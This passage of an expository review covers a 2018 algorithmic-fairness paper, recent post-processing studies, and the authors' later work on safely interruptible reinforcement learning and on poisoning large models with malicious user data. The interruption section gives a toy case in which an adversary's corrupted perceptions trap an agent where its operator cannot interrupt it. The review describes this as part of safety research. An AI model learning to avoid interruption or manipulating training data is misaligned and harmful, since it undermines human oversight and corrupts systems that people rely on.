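Works that cite the 2018 paper are hard to find. Chzhen and colleagues don't cite it in their 2020 paper, and neither do Divol and Gaucher, although their Δ(x) divides profiles in the same way as the 2018 paper. The paper seems to have had little influence on this line of research.

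### Tests of post-processing in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have applied post-processing to systems much like the black box that the 2018 paper assumes. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) worked with language models whose inner workings are hidden from users. They prompted the model to estimate both the outcome and the person's group, then trained a small fair classifier on the resulting probabilities. They tested this on five datasets with three fair algorithms and four models (GPT-4o and three open ones), without giving the classifier anyone's actual group.

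Leaving out the group estimates made the results worse in nearly all cases, which supports the claim that blind corrections work by inferring membership. The exceptions were on three datasets, including COMPAS, where race was hard to infer from the model's answers. A classifier trained on those answers to distinguish black from white defendants had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of only 0.656, where guessing gives 0.5. A bonus-malus that relied on this classifier would have to move every score by about 1.6 times the gap between the groups' average scores, compared with half the gap if it used actual race.

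On a dataset about income, the method did best with fewer than 1,000 training examples, because it reduces each person to four numbers. With more data, classifiers trained on the full records did better. An organisation with plenty of data and full access to its own model therefore has less reason to correct only the outputs.

Most of the recent studies require parity in decisions, but Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, return to equal averages. They let the user define a "happiness" function, which measures how much a person benefits from a decision, and require its average to be the same in two groups. A linear program finds the most accurate classifier that meets this condition. Unlike the 2018 correction, their method uses each person's group.

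Their synthetic example has two groups of loan applicants with equal chances of approval, but one group asks for $50,000 more per loan. Because about half of all applicants get a loan, equal approval rates leave a funding gap of about $25,000 per applicant. Equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues' requirement of equal error rates, left a gap of $25,384 and lowered accuracy from 83.3% to about 79.5%. Requiring equal average funding closed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The example favours their method by design, but it shows that equal averages are a sensible goal when the number being averaged is what people receive. A credit score is different, because a borrower usually benefits from it only by passing a cut-off.

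McConvey, Zhai and colleagues ran the most realistic test in *Fairness Theatre* (2026). They applied six after-the-fact corrections to an early-warning system that predicts which students will finish their programmes, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They did not change the underlying model, to imitate a college that buys its software from a vendor. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that already had an advantage, because the implementations used group size to decide who was disadvantaged.

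The 2018 correction would avoid that mistake because it compares average scores and ignores group size. But it can still produce what McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre, in which the reported metrics converge while some groups bear as many errors as before, or more. Anyone using it must also know whether a high score helps the person who receives it. At this college, advisers contact students with low predicted success, and international students had the highest predictions. A bonus for a struggling group could therefore remove its members from the list of students to contact. The study covers one college under simulated restrictions, so the size of these effects may differ elsewhere.

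### Whether the original score is the right yardstick

El Mhamdi and colleagues count any change to the original score as individual error. They describe a trade-off between removing group discrimination and judging individuals precisely, which assumes that the original score judges individuals precisely. If that assumption holds, the gap between the group averages is real and closing it introduces errors. There is less reason to stay close to a score that judges individuals imprecisely.

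The individual error doesn't measure whether a correction makes scores more accurate. In the three-profile example, the 2018 correction changes the scores of X, Y and Z from 9, 7 and 4 to 7, 9 and 6, so the individual error is 2. The correction would fix every score if the right scores were 7, 9 and 6, but it would make every score wrong by two points if the original scores were right.

Squared error is easier to justify than the largest change in score. If f is the best possible prediction of an outcome from the available information, then replacing it with another score g raises the expected squared error by exactly the average of (f − g)², so this average measures the accuracy lost. No similar identity holds for the largest change, and the 2018 paper doesn't require f to predict anything.

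But the recorded outcome can be biased too. Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge that the market salaries in their example might be discriminatory, and Lipton and colleagues note that fairness research often starts from data that reflect past discrimination. Accuracy on such data means agreement with a discriminatory record, so the objection applies to much of the field.

The best defence of the 2018 yardstick is that it limits new harm. Whatever the right score t(x) may be,

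|h(x) − t(x)| ≤ |f(x) − t(x)| + |h(x) − f(x)|.

The correction therefore cannot increase the error in anyone's score by more than the individual error. This holds even if nobody knows the right scores, as is usually the case when an outsider wants to correct a black box. The 2018 solution gives the strongest such guarantee of any blind correction that equalises the averages.

The target averages can also be set using some knowledge of the bias. If an audit found that the score was right on average for group 1 but half a point too low for group 2, the targets in the example would be 7.4 and 6.7 instead of two equal numbers. This helps less when the bias affects only some members of a group. If a score underrates people from one neighbourhood by several points, the two-group correction gives them at most the same bonus as everyone else in their zone. It also takes points from people in the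 other zone whom the score may never have overrated.

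## The authors' other work on harmful algorithms, from 2018 to the present

In May 2018, a month before the discrimination paper appeared, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Maurer posted another theoretical paper on AI that can do harm, written with Henrik Aslund, a master's student at EPFL. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Aslund, El Mhamdi et al., 2018) is about how a machine can learn safely when somebody is feeding it false information.

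### A safety condition for learning machines

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding some of its actions. A human operator may need to interrupt the agent. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already shown how to stop some agents from learning to avoid interruptions, but they assumed that the agent perceives its surroundings correctly. Aslund and colleagues add an adversary who can corrupt what the agent perceives.

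Åslund (2018), in a master's thesis with the same title, gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car always takes the route that looks best, an attacker can use false traffic reports to lure it onto a forest road and ambush it. A car that sometimes takes another route is harder to trap but takes longer to arrive.

The thesis also has a toy example with three situations, x, y and z. In y, the agent's best action is a, which leads to z. In z, its best action is b, which earns 16 points and leads back to y. The operator can interrupt the agent only in y. If an adversary makes z look like y, the agent chooses a in z, loses 30 points and gets stuck there, where the operator can't interrupt it. An agent that always picks the action it rates highest never escapes, but one that occasionally tries another action eventually does.

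Åslund calls an agent virtuously safe if it meets five conditions. It must always keep some chance of taking actions other than the best one, and it must be possible to spread that chance more evenly, so that an adversary can't simply plan for the second-best action. The probability of a dangerous action must fall to zero, or as close to zero as the designer wants. The agent must not learn to avoid interruptions, and its learning must converge. Åslund proves that two designs meet all five conditions, but the convergence proof assumes a finite environment and an adversary who has not yet attacked.

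Both papers express a social concern as a mathematical condition. The discrimination paper looks for the best score that meets its condition, while Åslund's definition is a checklist that doesn't rank the agents that pass.

Both also leave the most contestable choice to the user. The discrimination method requires the user to name the groups and their target averages. Åslund counts an action as dangerous if its reward is at or below a chosen threshold, so the theorem offers no protection when a designer mistakenly gives a harmful action a high reward.

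### The 2019 book and the 2020 thesis

El Mhamdi and Hoang wrote *Le fabuleux chantier*, a 2019 book in French for a general audience, about making AI "robustly beneficial". Before publication, they posted a chapter-by-chapter summary on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for comments. Their main example is YouTube's recommendation system, which they say accounts for 70% of views on the site. They list bias among the side effects of such systems, along with filter bubbles, addiction, junk news and loss of privacy.

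They had planned to call the book "AI kills", because they held recommendation systems partly responsible for the spread of anti-vaccination content and the stigmatisation of minorities in Myanmar. They changed the title after forum readers objected. Like the 2018 paper, the Myanmar case concerns harm to a group, but the harm comes from what the system promotes, so correcting individuals' scores, as the paper does, would not prevent it.

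According to EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* (2019), Hoang and El Mhamdi want researchers to restate ethical questions in computational terms. That fairly describes how the 2018 paper treats discrimination, although neither the EPFL article nor the forum summary mentions the paper. The Robustly Beneficial Wiki, which they wrote mainly with Louis Faucon, lists algorithmic bias among 15 problems that make it hard to get algorithms to do what people really want.

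In the forum summary, El Mhamdi and Hoang also argue that nobody can greatly slow AI progress, because the financial, political and moral incentives to continue are too strong. They would rather put the effort into making influential systems beneficial. They are wary of off switches too, since a hacker or a drunk or blackmailed engineer could press one. This wariness is somewhat at odds with the 2018 work on reinforcement learning, in which El Mhamdi and the other authors made safe interruption a requirement.

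El Mhamdi's (2020) doctoral thesis at EPFL, *Robust Distributed Learning*, studies what happens when many machines train a model together and some of them send faulty or malicious data. El Mhamdi proves that the usual method of averaging all the contributions is fragile, and offers three algorithms as remedies. Krum replaces the average with a more robust rule, Bulyan strengthens such rules for models with very many parameters, and Kardam filters contributions when the machines don't work in step. The abstract does not mention discrimination.

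There is still a mathematical link, because the 2018 correction also depends on averages estimated from data. If a tenth of the people sampled from group 2 in the three-profile example are fakes with profile Z, the measured gap rises from 1.2 to 1.42 and the bonus from 2 to about 2.22. The real average of group 2 then ends up 0.13 points above that of group 1. The error is small because each fake person adds only one profile to the count. In distributed training, by contrast, a single malicious machine can send numbers of any size and so move a plain average to any value.

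### Why large models may be impossible to secure

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) applies this concern about unreliable data to language models and recommendation systems. Its eight authors include El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Hoang but not Maurer. They revised it in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

They argue that the most accurate large models memorise huge amounts of data from users who differ widely, some of whom are fake. Training such a model involves averaging vectors (long lists of numbers) computed from each user's data, so they expect secure training to be at least as hard as computing a secure average. Known theorems limit how accurate a secure average can be.

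The theorem about malicious users has a short proof that works even when each user reports a single number. Suppose 900 users report −1, 100 report +1, and 100 of them all are malicious. If the malicious users are the ones reporting +1, the honest average is −1. If they are instead among those reporting −1, the honest average is about −0.78. The data are identical in both cases, so no method can tell them apart. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is about −0.89, which is off by 0.11 in either case.

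With N users of whom f are malicious, and honest vectors of length up to Δ, no method can guarantee an error below fΔ/(N − f). El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has 10¹² parameters, no method can guarantee a squared error below about 10⁶. In the same calculation, the vectors can have a squared length of 10¹², so the error is only about a thousandth of their length. The theorem doesn't establish that an error of this size would make a model dangerous.

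A second theorem covers differential privacy, which guarantees that removing any one user's data would barely change the result. It implies that computing an accurate average privately requires far more users than the model has parameters, so a model with trillions of parameters would require more users than there are people.

The step from averages to large models is argued but not completely proved, and it relies on users differing greatly from one another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can resist malicious users when most users are honest and each honest user supplies plenty of similar data.

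The proof about malicious users also implies, though they do not say so, that defending a model against manipulation can make it less fair to small groups. A method that ignores the 100 unusual users gets the right answer if those users are fake, but if they are an honest minority, it leaves them out of the average and its error doubles from 0.11 to 0.22.

### Discrimination in large models

El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat discrimination as one of several harms, and discuss it mostly when criticising how companies fix their models. They first criticise testing, because human reviewers can check only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and 15% of each day's Google searches are new. Testing may also miss bias against people who are under-represented in the organisation that builds the model, or whose lives the media in its home country undervalue. On under-representation, they cite *Gender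 Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software, which the 2018 discrimination paper also cites.

There are so many possible prompts that testers will probably miss rare failures. This matters less for a gap between group averages, because a random sample can measure the gap without covering every case. With samples of 10,000 people from each group, the standard error of the gap is at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 10. But somebody still has to think of comparing those groups, and under-representation is harmful because it makes that less likely.

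They also doubt that fixes last. In 2018, after press coverage, Google changed how its translation service handled Turkish pronouns, which don't indicate gender. In 2021 researchers reported a similar problem with Hungarian. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that developers have to adapt manual fixes to every new model, and that old problems can return in updated ones.

Only part of the 2018 correction would carry over when a company replaces the score function. Its division of profiles into two zones stays valid because it depends only on the groups. The bonus has to be recalculated because its size depends on the gap in the old scores. If the new score in the three-profile example had a gap of only 0.4, keeping the old two-point bonus would put group 2 ahead by 0.8.

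El Mhamdi and colleagues also object to machine learning itself. They call fitting and generalising past data "a disputable political stand, which normalizes the status quo". They want people to decide first which texts deserve to be repeated and amplified, and point to Tournesol, a non-profit project that collects human judgments about online content, as a model. El Mhamdi, Hoang and Maurer all helped write a 2021 paper about Tournesol.

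The 2018 method is much more conservative, since it keeps the trained score as nearly intact as equal averages allow.

In their most far-reaching proposal, El-Mhamdi and colleagues want regulators to presume that large models break the law, including data protection and anti-discrimination law, even without evidence of a violation. Developers would have to prove compliance to an independent agency before selling a model, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. One reason is that companies hold the information outsiders would need to prove a violation.

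They base this presumption on their impossibility theorems and on the many problems already found in large models. Only the second reason applies directly to discrimination, because the theorems concern privacy and malicious data. The case for presuming discrimination therefore rests on past incidents and the limits of testing. That may be enough to justify putting the burden of proof on developers, but it is not a mathematical result.

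The 2018 paper proposes using generative models to repair a score already in use. By 2023, however, three of its authors were warning against generative models trained on user data and calling for a moratorium on deploying and selling large models.

This need not mean that they had changed their minds about the earlier method. A credit score is one number per person, and each group's average is easy to define. A chatbot produces text in response to an unlimited range of prompts, so there is no single average to equalise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not discuss the comparison. Their reference list, which has El Mhamdi's publications under both E and M, includes the thesis and the 2019 book but not the discrimination paper.

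The moratorium also differs in tone from the 2019 book, in which El Mhamdi and Hoang argued against trying to slow AI down. The two positions are compatible if read narrowly, since the moratorium covers large-scale deployment and commercial use, and the 2022 paper calls for more research on security. But a ban on selling large models would weaken the financial incentives that El Mhamdi and Hoang had considered too strong to resist.

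### El Mhamdi's departure from Google

El Mhamdi was working part-time at Google while holding a university post. In January 2022 Google refused to let El Mhamdi publish the paper on large models, according to an April 2023 New York Times report, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, but El Mhamdi refused to make them and released the paper through École Polytechnique. El Mhamdi resigned from Google in 2023, citing "research censorship" as one reason. A footnote in the paper's 2023 revision describes the obstruction more mildly, as a long delay in Google's approval system.

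The newspaper describes El Mhamdi's paper as a warning about cybersecurity and privacy and does not mention its passages on discrimination. It does report that in 2020 Google blocked a paper by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who warned that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory language. A Google spokesman told the newspaper that responsible AI remained "a top priority", but the article gives no explanation from Google for its decision on El Mhamdi's paper.
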